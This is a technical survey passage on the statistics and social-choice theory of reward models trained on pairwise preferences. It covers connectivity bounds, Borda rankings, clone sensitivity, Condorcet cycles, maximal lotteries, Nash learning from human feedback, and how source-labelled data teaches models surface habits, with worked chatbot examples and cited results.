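$$\lambda = \min_{d}\;\frac{\text{average of }(d_i-d_j)^2\text{ over the pairs compared in training}}{\text{variance of }d_i\text{ over the candidates that matter in use}}.$$

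The numerator measures how much the two sets of scores differ in their margins on the training data, and the denominator measures how much they differ where the developer will use them. If the ratio is close to zero, two very different sets of scores fit the training data almost equally well. The minimum is the ratio in the worst such case.

For a fixed list whose candidates all matter equally, $\lambda$ equals the number of candidates times the Fiedler value of the comparison graph. The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records how large a share of the comparisons each pair receives. It is zero exactly when the graph falls into separate pieces. For the four wine-stain answers, the connectivity depends on how the company spreads its comparisons:

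| Pairs compared, in equal shares | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| All six pairs | 2.67 |
| Only A–B, B–C and C–D | 0.78 |
| Only A–B and C–D | 0 |

The chain of three pairs determines all the scores in principle, but errors accumulate along it. Comparing A directly with D would catch an error that the three comparisons could miss.

For a reward model, the same definition applies with $d$ as the difference between two functions that the network could represent. If the scores are linear in some features, the calculation finds the combination of features that varies least within the training pairs, relative to how much it varies in use. Suppose every training pair in the wine-stain example had two answers with the same number of steps. The pairs would then give no information about the weight on steps, and connectivity would be zero for any use where the number of steps varies, even with a million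 such pairs.

A more flexible network can represent more functions that fit the training pairs but disagree elsewhere, so expanding the class of functions can lower connectivity but never raise it. Pukdee and colleagues suggest calculating connectivity for a linear model first, because the result is an upper bound for any richer model that includes the linear one.

### How margin and connectivity affect accuracy

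A reward model puts two responses in the right order whenever its error in estimating their margin is smaller than the true margin. Pukdee and colleagues turn this observation into a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs in the right order. With high probability, for any threshold $k$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; P\big(|\text{true margin}|\ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{D\,C}{k^2\lambda}.$$

Here $C$ grows with the flexibility of the class of functions and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and $D$ is a constant. The first term is the share of test pairs that are at least $k$ apart in true quality. The second term is a penalty for estimation error. Raising the threshold $k$ reduces the penalty but excludes more close pairs from the first term, so an intermediate $k$ gives the best guarantee.

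Halving connectivity doubles the penalty, and halving every true margin quadruples it if the other quantities stay the same. Since $C$ is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, making up for halved connectivity takes about four times as much data. The bound assumes that the true scores follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can represent them. It also leaves $D$ unspecified, so a developer can use it to compare data collection plans but not to predict a reward model's accuracy.

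Pukdee and colleagues tested how margins affect reward models, using their 16 synthetic items. They created two sets of true scores that ranked the items in the same order. One set came from a random neural network, so some scores were almost equal, and the other was evenly spaced. Reward models trained on small samples were considerably more accurate for the evenly spaced scores. The advantage was largest on the closest 10% and 30% of pairs and shrank as the sample grew.

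### Four preference datasets and one test

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real preference data. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets:

- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness
- PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection from Peking University that focuses on safety
- SHP, Stanford's collection of preferences inferred from votes on Reddit
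- UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions

Each model was a linear head on fixed representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The researchers tested all four on the same UltraFeedback test, using an existing reward model to supply the correct answers. For this experiment, they replaced the variance in the connectivity formula with the average squared disagreement on the test pairs.

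| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test (× 0.0001) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat both safety-related datasets, which fits its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, with larger margins than SHP but lower connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both large margins and high connectivity.

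Four datasets are weak evidence for that conclusion. They differ in topic, label source and probably the number of labelling errors, any of which could affect accuracy. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, yet accuracy on it was no lower. The table also shows the margins the models learned, whereas the bound concerns true margins, and a model can learn a large margin for a pair it ranks wrongly.

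The connectivity estimates also look unstable. When training and test pairs come from the same source, connectivity should approach 1 with enough data, but UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set was 0.0009. This is probably because each representation contains 4,096 numbers and the measure depends on the single worst-covered combination of them, which cannot be estimated well from 10,000 pairs. The measure may still be useful for spotting a gross mismatch, such as using safety data for a general-purpose model.

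### How shared weights can reverse a unanimous preference

When each candidate has its own free score, the Bradley-Terry fit never reverses a unanimous preference, as long as every judge compares every pair. Suppose every judge prefers Y to Z. Any judge who ranks Z above some third candidate also ranks Y above it, so Y beats each third candidate at least as often as Z does. Y also wins every comparison with Z, so it has more wins in total. Because the best fit reproduces each candidate's number of wins, Y gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues treat this as a special case of the broader result that free scores rank candidates by their Borda score, the chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn rival.

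Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee can fail when the score is a linear function of fixed features. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide family of other convex losses.

Suppose judges care about two features of a laundry answer, its detail and its attention to fabric safety. Two-thirds of the judges add the two together and prefer the higher total. The other third only want less detail.

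| Answer | Detail | Safety | Majority's total | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| F | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| G | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| H | 0 | 3 | 3 | No |

The majority ranks the three training answers E, F, G, and the minority ranks them G, F, E, so each training pair splits two to one. The best fit gives E over F and F over G the same margin, 0.47. E and F differ only by one unit of detail, so the weight on detail must be 0.47. F and G differ by one unit of detail and one unit of safety, so the two weights must add up to 0.47. The weight on safety is therefore zero, although two-thirds of the judges value safety as much as detail.

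The chatbot then writes answer H. Every judge would prefer H to G, the majority because H has a higher total and the minority because H has less detail. The fitted model scores H 0.47 lower than G and predicts that H would win 39% of the time.

More data could fix this error, because comparing H with G would show that safety matters. Ge and colleagues' theorem is stronger, because the training data in their counterexample already includes the unanimous preference. They add a near-copy of each of three answers. In the laundry version, the copies of E and F have 0.01 less detail than the originals, and the copy of G has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more safety. Every judge prefers the copy of G to G. When judges compare all 15 pairs, the weights are about 0.46 for detail and 0.02 for safety, and the copy of G still scores 0.004 below G.

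The unanimous vote loses because each comparison moves a shared weight in proportion to the difference between the two answers on that feature. G and its copy differ by only 0.01 and 0.02, so their comparison barely moves the weights. Twelve other comparisons involve differences of about 1 or 2 and largely determine the weights, which then set the order of G and its copy.

The model also can't satisfy everyone by making all the weights larger. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that when judges disagree about a pair, a large margin in either direction increases the loss. Disagreement therefore limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, comparisons that are common, or whose candidates have very different features, have the most influence on how training sets the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy produce the same failure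 with three candidates and a single, perfectly consistent judge when they limit the weights explicitly.

The published proof by Ge and colleagues contains an incorrect parameter value. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) say in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that it can be corrected without changing the theorem. The result's practical importance is less certain, because large groups of judges are rarely unanimous and a reversal of 0.004 between near-identical answers hardly matters. The failure on H matters more, because policy optimisation would steer the chatbot away from an answer that everyone would have preferred. Hollender and Kraiczy also argue that unanimity is more realistic when the "judges" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as when a model is trained on comparisons made under a written constitution.

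### What is known for richer models

Hollender and Kraiczy show that making the scoring function more flexible does not remove the problem. It persists for polynomials of any fixed degree, even with only two features and three judges. It also persists for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, when the parameters have a suitable finite limit. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

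These are worst-case results, and the examples need more candidates as the model grows, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The extra candidates use up the function's flexibility, leaving it unable to treat the unanimous pair separately. If the dataset stays the same size while the model grows, the model eventually becomes flexible enough to give every training response its own score, and unanimity holds again for those responses. Large reward models may be closer to that situation because they have far more parameters than training comparisons. But the scores of unseen responses still depend on which of many well-fitting functions training happens to find.

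Changing the training data can restore the guarantee in an idealised case. Hollender and Kraiczy describe each comparison by the difference between its two candidates' features. If these differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and at least two judges have different priorities, a linear reward model respects every unanimous preference, including those on pairs outside the training data. If the lengths vary, the guarantee can fail even when the directions are evenly spread. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but they may need to reweight the data or collect more to spread the directions evenly. Even when the guarantee holds, the model can overrule a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect, because a rule that always followed the majority would switch completely from one group's priorities to the other's as the first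 group's share fell from 51% to 49%.

Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a voting procedure. It ranks candidates by how many rivals each one beats by majority vote, but considers only rankings that a linear function can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. The procedure requires reliable information about which pairs are unanimous and which candidate the majority prefers in each pair. Ordinary reward model data have only one vote per pair, so they do not provide this information.

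Nasipuri and colleagues combine the two kinds of score. A linear function can produce only some rankings. If three candidates have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, the middle one can never come first, and only two of the six orders are possible. They therefore add a separate correction to each candidate's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the unanimous preferences and, as far as cycles allow, the majority ones. In the example, a correction of just over 1 puts the middle candidate first.

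The corrections are free scores, so a new response has no correction, just as it has no score on a leaderboard. Only the linear part can score unseen text. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each comparison that the linear part gets wrong by itself. On real preferences from a deliberation study, the resulting linear model violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

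## Why adding or copying candidates can change the ranking

When every judge compares every pair, free scores never reverse a unanimous preference. But adding a candidate to the pool, or copying an existing one, can still change the order of the scores even if no judge changes their mind.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the principle that a third option should not affect the choice between two others. In the psychologist Duncan Luce's version, the ratio between people's chances of choosing two items from a menu stays the same whatever else is on it. The Bradley-Terry model and its extension to longer menus, Plackett-Luce, both assume this. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, they predict that people will pick A 2.7 times as often as B from a menu of two, five or fifty.

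*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails for text. Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" should leave the share choosing "dog" at a half, but a model that assumes IIA lowers it to a third. Every text has near-equivalents, so Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences for text do not satisfy IIA.

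They also tested the consequences using answers from GPT-3.5, which tends to be brief, and GPT-4, which tends to be more informative, to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. When simulated judges saw one answer of each kind and most preferred GPT-4's, the reward model learned to score GPT-4's answers higher. When they saw one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it learned to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, although a large majority still preferred GPT-4's. To see why, suppose 70% of judges want an informative answer and don't mind which one. Each of the three GPT-4 answers gets about 23% of the choices, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30% and therefore the highest score.

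Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" when judges choose between pairs. With only two options, there is no third to split the vote. But a different version of IIA, which the economist Kenneth Arrow applied to groups, can still fail. It requires that whether a group ranks A above B depend only on how its members rank A against B. Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet this condition and a few other modest ones. Training on pairs is a way of combining people's rankings, and the next result shows how it breaks Arrow's condition.

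### Free scores follow the average win rate

Take a single prompt and a pool of responses in which response $y$ makes up a share $D(y)$. The developer draws both sides of each comparison at random from the pool. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of judges who prefer $y$ to $z$, counting a response as tied with itself. The Borda score of $y$ is its average chance of beating a rival from the pool:

$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

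With unlimited data, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score $r(y)$ is

$$D(y)\sum_z D(z)\,\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big].$$

At the best fit the slope is zero, which gives

$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z)).$$

The right-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for $y$. It is the same function of the fitted score for every response, and it rises with that score. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted score.

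The proof doesn't require judges to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. When they do, the better of two responses has the higher win rate against every rival, so the order is the same for any pool. Otherwise, the order can depend on $D$.

### Copies of a third answer

Suppose a customer asks the laundry company how to clean a silk blouse, and its chatbot gives three kinds of answer:

- Answer A: wash it by hand.
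- Answer B: wash it by hand or take it to a dry cleaner.
- Answer C: take it to a dry cleaner.

Half the judges rank the answers A, B, C. Another 40% want to know about the dry cleaner and rank them B, C, A. The remaining 10% want one definite instruction, preferably the dry cleaner, and rank them C, A, B. A therefore beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 90 to 10, and A ties with C.

If the shares of the three answers in the pool are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the difference between the Borda scores of A and B is

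$$B(A)-B(B) = 0.1a + 0.1b - 0.4c = 0.1 - 0.5c.$$

A comes first only while C makes up less than 20% of the pool. In the table below, the pool always has four differently worded versions of A and four of B, and the number of versions of C varies. Judges treat versions of the same answer as equal.

| Versions of C | C's share of the pool | A's Borda score | B's Borda score | Fitted chance that A beats B |
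|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.544 | 0.500 | 55% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.540 | 0.540 | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.536 | 0.573 | 46% |

In all three cases, 60% of judges prefer A to B. Adding two paraphrases of "take it to a dry cleaner" puts B first. The margins are small, but policy optimisation can magnify them. With β at 0.1, the first pool multiplies the chatbot's odds of writing A rather than B by about six, while the third pool divides them by nearly five.

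Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a similar case in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Two-fifths of their simulated judges ranked three colours red, green, blue, and three-fifths ranked them blue, red, green. Blue beats red by 3 to 2 whether or not green is an option. But when green is included, five judges give red 7 wins in total and blue 6, because all of them prefer red to green. The researchers used 2,048 generated comparisons to fine-tune copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, as a reward model and a policy. The policy almost always answered blue when the data included only red and blue, and red when the data also included green. This is a toy task with one-word answers, but it shows that the effect persists after training with a neural network and reinforcement learning.

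Defenders of Borda's rule can reply that C is relevant to comparing A and B. Nine in ten judges prefer B to C, but only half prefer A to C, which suggests that B is acceptable to more people. Halpern and colleagues say the rule's main attraction is that it favours responses few people strongly object to. Its critics complain that it favours bland responses for the same reason. The defenders' argument justifies counting C as a rival, but not letting the number of copies of C decide whether A or B ranks higher.

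Some developers collect several votes on each pair and train only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. In the blouse example, B would then overtake A only if C made up more than half of the pool. This makes the ranking less sensitive to copies, but they can still change it.

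### Why the problem is worse for open-ended outputs

The operators of a fixed list, such as a chatbot leaderboard, can decide who is on it and remove duplicates. A pool of sampled responses has no agreed membership, because a language model fills it with reworded versions of its most common answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer depends as much on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses as on what people prefer. One company's language model might suggest a dry cleaner in 11% of its answers and another's in 27%. Even with the same judges, the two companies could end up training their chatbots to give different advice.

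Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a general version of this result. If the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model for a pool gives the wrong win rate for at least one pair of responses, then sampling the same responses in some other proportions changes the margins between their best-fitting scores. The best-fitting reward therefore depends on the sampling distribution whenever preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

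The proof constructs the second pool by choosing a pair, $y$ and $z$, for which the fitted model gives the wrong win rate. It halves the share of every response except $z$ and increases the share of $z$ to make up the difference. The old scores no longer predict the correct average win rate for $y$, because the error on $z$ now has more weight. The best fit always gets these averages right, so the scores that best fit the new pool must be different. The theorem complements the earlier result that training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model on the pairs that judges compared.

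The dependence on the pool matters most when developers train in several rounds. After each round, the policy produces different responses, so the best-fitting scores change even if people's preferences stay the same. Munos and colleagues argue that the developer must then relearn the reward model from scratch. They propose a model that takes two responses together as input and predicts which one a person would prefer. With unlimited data, it would output the share of people who prefer the first response, which does not depend on the pool, but when data is limited it will be less accurate for pairs that are rare in training.

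Real reward models only approximate the conditions of these theorems. They cannot set each response's score independently, and Ge and colleagues note that a reward linear in fixed features cannot in general reproduce the Borda ranking. Most responses also appear in only one comparison, but a network that gives similar texts similar scores effectively pools their results. The score for a type of answer should then largely reflect how well it does against the types it is usually compared with.

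### Giving copies less weight

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a change to the loss that makes copies matter less. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one gives the two nearly the same score and barely changes the scores of the existing responses. Both differences must stay within any chosen tolerance, however small, when the new response is close enough to the existing one. They prove that the standard loss fails this test, even with a penalty on large scores.

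Their alternative gives each response a weight based on how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space, usually by using a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the pool. The weighted loss is

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

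where the second term is the penalty on large scores and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three responses at the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third response is added at (0.9, 1), the weights of the first two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response gets 0.025 and its copy gets 0.395, a total of 0.42. Most of the copy's weight comes from the response it duplicates, so the loss changes little. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones, provided that judges' preferences change smoothly across the space.

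The weighted method ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, so C's influence in the blouse example depends on how much of the space its versions cover. B comes first if they cover a third of the space, and A comes first if they cover 15%. The winner no longer depends on the number of copies, but it does depend on how the developer chooses to measure distance.

That choice is difficult for text. "Wash it in cold water" and "Wash it in hot water" differ by one word, so a method based on wording may treat them as near-copies. Judges who know about silk will have very different opinions of them, which violates the smoothness condition. The developer also has to set the boundaries of the space. Procaccia and colleagues used a high-dimensional cube in their main experiment, and much of it may not correspond to any sensible answer.

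In that experiment, the researchers used GPT-4o mini to write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and to simulate three types of judges, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, answers about romance received the highest average reward, but answers about art did after the researchers added near-copies to the dataset. With the weighted loss, the average rewards for all three topics stayed about the same, and the result was similar when the researchers defined the space differently.

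This is evidence that clones can change a reward model even when each response appears in a single comparison, but not that they often do so in practice. The experiment covers one prompt, and Procaccia and colleagues say that ordinary answers to it might not split so neatly into topics. They suggest that future research measure how common clones are. They also suggest grouping similar responses into clusters before training, which would give each cluster more comparisons.

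### Cycles

In the blouse example, A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. Now suppose the share of judges who rank the answers A, B, C falls from 50% to 48%, and the share who rank them C, A, B rises from 10% to 12%. A still beats B by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 88 to 12, but C now beats A by 52 to 48. Every judge has a consistent ranking, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied it.

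Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. If there are no cycles, the responses can be ordered so that each one beats all those after it, and any scores that decrease along that order will match the majority. Liu and colleagues also show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so it is enough to check triples.

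Chatbots can beat each other in a cycle even when everyone agrees which individual responses are better. Munos and colleagues give an example based on a classic dice puzzle. Chatbot A writes responses of quality 2, 4 and 9, B writes 1, 6 and 8, and C writes 3, 5 and 7, each with equal probability. If the better response always wins, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five out of nine comparisons. A reward model could score every response correctly, but any ranking of the three chatbots would contradict at least one of these results.

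### Maximal lotteries

When preferences form a cycle, a developer can give each candidate a probability of being chosen instead of picking a single winner. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that is at least as likely to win as to lose against any other set, when a randomly chosen judge compares one candidate drawn from each.

In the blouse cycle, A leads B by 20 percentage points, B leads C by 76 and C leads A by 4. In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the lead in the contest between the other two. The maximal lottery therefore returns A 76% of the time, B 4% and C 20%. Always answering with any one of the three candidates wins exactly half of the comparisons against this lottery.

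The lottery returns C five times as often as B, although 88% of judges prefer B to C. B gets a low probability because it loses clearly to A and beats only C. By contrast, Borda's rule ranks B first if the three answers have equal shares of the pool, so the choice of rule can matter a lot when people disagree. A drawback of randomising is that many users receive an answer that most people would swap for another.

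Maximal lotteries have several properties that Borda's rule lacks. If one candidate beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always returns it, as with blue in the colour experiment, with or without green. Exact copies of C would share its 20% without affecting A or B. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery, no matter how similar they are. For example, if 51% of judges prefer one version of C to another, the entire 20% goes to that version. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions.

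### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a language model. Munos and colleagues define the goal as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a judge prefers a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither of two competing policies could do better by changing its responses. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no KL penalty, it is the maximal lottery.

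In the main version of the method, the policy writes one response to a prompt, and an opponent that blends the current policy with the starting model writes another. A preference model estimates the chance that the first response beats the second, and training uses this estimate in place of a reward, along with a KL penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting where each response has its own adjustable probability, the policy converges to the equilibrium. Its distance from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps, and the developer doesn't need to store earlier policies.

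Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a related method on a three-way tie, in which equal groups of judges had cyclic preferences over three colours. With this method, the language model learned to give each colour about a third of the time. A policy trained with PPO on a reward model always gave the same colour, which was green in that run.

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large Google language model as the judge. The judge preferred the Nash policy's summaries to those of a reward-trained policy 60% of the time with the best of six settings for the blend, and 28% of the time with the worst. A policy trained only to beat the fixed starting model won 15% of its comparisons with the reward-trained policy. Apart from the KL penalty, its training objective was its Borda score with the starting model's responses as the pool. Munos and colleagues warn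 that the test did not compare the two approaches fairly, because the approaches used different learned models whose quality may have differed.

Maximizing average reward and maximizing how often a policy wins can lead to different results even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy can write the second response only if it writes the first twice as often. Mixing the first two gives an average reward of 0.73, which is higher than the 0.69 from always writing the third. But a judge would prefer the third response to a draw from the mixture 50.5% of the time. Reward training favors the mixture because its occasional large gains outweigh its frequent smaller losses, whereas Nash learning considers only how often a policy wins.

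Halpern and colleagues review Gölz and colleagues' theoretical argument for Nash learning. In their model, each judge assigns each response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the values multiplied by a number $\eta$. A larger $\eta$ means that judges' choices follow their values more strictly. A method's worst-case loss is the largest possible ratio of the highest achievable average value to the average value that the method achieves. For large $\eta$, this ratio is at least about $\eta$ for a policy that fully maximises a Bradley-Terry reward, but at most about $\eta/2$ for a maximal lottery. No method can guarantee a lower ratio from one anonymous comparison per judge. The difference could be much smaller in typical cases.

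Nash learning doesn't always protect minorities. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium has a single response if one response beats all the others by majority vote, and at least three otherwise. If 51% of people prefer a particular answer to every alternative, the policy will always give that answer, so offering users several samples wouldn't help the other 49%. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proposes training policies to write several different responses for the user to choose from. Such a policy can guarantee a win rate of $k/(k+1)$ with $k$ responses, and the paper proves that sampling repeatedly from the Nash policy does not achieve this.

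### How often one score is good enough

Giving each of sixteen responses a single score takes 16 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 120. Scores can also identify the best response when preferences contain cycles, as long as the best response isn't in one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so a reward model that scores the fourth highest will choose correctly.

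*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that training a reward model respects majority preferences when a single judge labels each pair. But each pair's "majority" is then one vote, and if those votes contain no cycles, counting each candidate's wins reproduces their order. The proof therefore shows that training is faithful to the labels, but not that the labels represent the population.

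Theoretical estimates of how often cycles occur vary greatly. Liu and colleagues generated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% produced a cycle. They also prove that if each judge's ranking is random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, whether all rankings are equally likely or some responses tend to rank higher than others. In both cases, however, the win rates across the whole population follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the population as a whole has no cycles. The cycles arise because a limited panel of judges votes on many nearly equal responses. The theorem also shows only that there is almost certainly a cycle somewhere in the list, and that cycle may not involve the responses that matter.

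Most of the recent measurements of cycles concern AI judges. Random errors alone can create cycles, and a judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce one in 25% of triples. But the cycles in AI judges' choices don't seem to come only from random errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models' choices were significantly less consistent than noise around a single ranking would produce, in every combination of model and dataset. Statistical significance doesn't show how large the inconsistencies are. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cyclic judgments in all four groups of three chatbots it studied, including a group whose win rates on a public leaderboard ranged from 14.7% to 51.3%.

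*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that asking a language model to reason before comparing two responses made its choices more accurate but also more likely to form cycles. Methods that gave each response a range of possible scores and compared the ranges could in principle produce cycles, like the dice, but they rarely did.

None of these results shows how often majorities of people form cycles over responses to the same prompt, which would determine whether a single reward is adequate for a chatbot. Cycles should be rarest where people agree on what makes an answer good, as with factual questions, and more common for matters of taste or opinion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the work linking Nash learning and maximal lotteries to alignment as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". To check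 whether cycles affect a particular chatbot, a developer can sample triples of responses and have several people compare every pair in each triple, which takes three comparisons per person per triple.

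## What the method of generating candidates teaches the model

In the silk-blouse example, adding paraphrases of one answer changed which of the other two ranked higher. Developers also choose the sources of the preferred and rejected responses, and in some datasets that choice completely determines the reward.

### The score as a log ratio

Suppose a developer draws every chosen response from one source and every rejected response from another, independently of each other. Let $p_+(y)$ be the chance that the chosen source produces response $y$, and $p_-(y)$ the chance that the rejected source does. In the resulting data, the odds that $y$ is the winner when it meets $y'$ are

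$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}=\frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(y')/p_-(y')}.$$

The right-hand side is a ratio of one positive number per response, so the data pass the test for the Bradley-Terry formula. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, training recovers the score

$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)},$$

plus the usual arbitrary constant for each prompt. The formula contains nothing about what people want. Their preferences affect the score only through the developer's choice of sources.

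Suppose the laundry company has a strong chatbot and a weak one. It labels every answer from the strong chatbot as chosen and every answer from the weak one as rejected, without asking a judge. The two chatbots give the four wine-stain answers at different rates. The strong one also ends 60% of its answers with "Happy washing!", whatever the advice, and the weak one does so 20% of the time.

| Answer | Strong chatbot | Weak chatbot | Score with sign-off | Score without sign-off |
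|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 2.48 | 0.69 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 1.50 | −0.29 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 0.69 | −1.10 |
| D | 10% | 40% | −0.29 | −2.08 |

The sign-off adds 1.79 points to any answer's score. "Use cold water. Happy washing!" gets the same score as the full instructions without the sign-off.

Policy optimisation can exaggerate the habit of signing off. If the company trains the weak chatbot on this reward with β at 1, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by $p_+/p_-$, which makes it an exact copy of the strong chatbot. With β at 0.5, the best policy signs off 90% of the time, more often than either original chatbot.

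### Marks of which model wrote the text

*DCRM* (2025) sorts common preference datasets into three types. Developers can sample both responses from one model and have a reward model label them, sample from different models and have a reward model or language model judge them, or always prefer the stronger model's response. The laundry company used the last method, which is the cheapest because it needs no judge.

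Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how much a surface feature gives away in such data. If the chosen source uses the feature with probability $p_c$ and the rejected source with probability $p_r$, a classifier that sees only this feature can pick the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

For the sign-off, this is 70%, while a classifier that knew the correct order of the four answers would reach only 75%. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the gap between the two chatbots' habits stays the same. The gap can also be larger on some kinds of prompt than on average. If one model boxes its final answers in mathematics and the other does so in science, these habits may cancel out over the whole dataset, but a network that recognises the topic can still use them.

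Curci and colleagues tested the effect with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs, using the policy itself as an implicit reward model in the Bradley-Terry loss. They took a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by a language model, and regenerated the responses so that a larger model always wrote the chosen one and a smaller model the rejected one. Training a small model, OLMo2-1B, on the original dataset raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training it on the regenerated pairs lowered the score by 0.1 points, averaged over several pairings of larger and smaller models.

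A simple classifier learned to tell chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems using 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs. It ranked a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

The comparison with the original dataset doesn't isolate these cues, because the original also had a judge able to check each response. Curci and colleagues therefore tried a third dataset, with nine models and no judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark results and always preferred the response from the higher tier. A middle-tier model's response was chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, which weakened the link between its habits and the label. The average gain was larger than with a single pair of models for three of the four models they trained, rising from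 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B, but it fell slightly for Mistral 7B. All the gains stayed well below those from the judged data. Mixing sources weakens the link to the label only for habits unrelated to quality. If better models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about mixing models. They trained six language models with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts, then gave each 100 harmful requests and counted how often it fully complied.

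| Source of the pairs | Llama 3.1 8B complied | Qwen2.5 7B complied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's response chosen, the model's own rejected | 56% | 66% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 30% | 39% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 27% | 41% |
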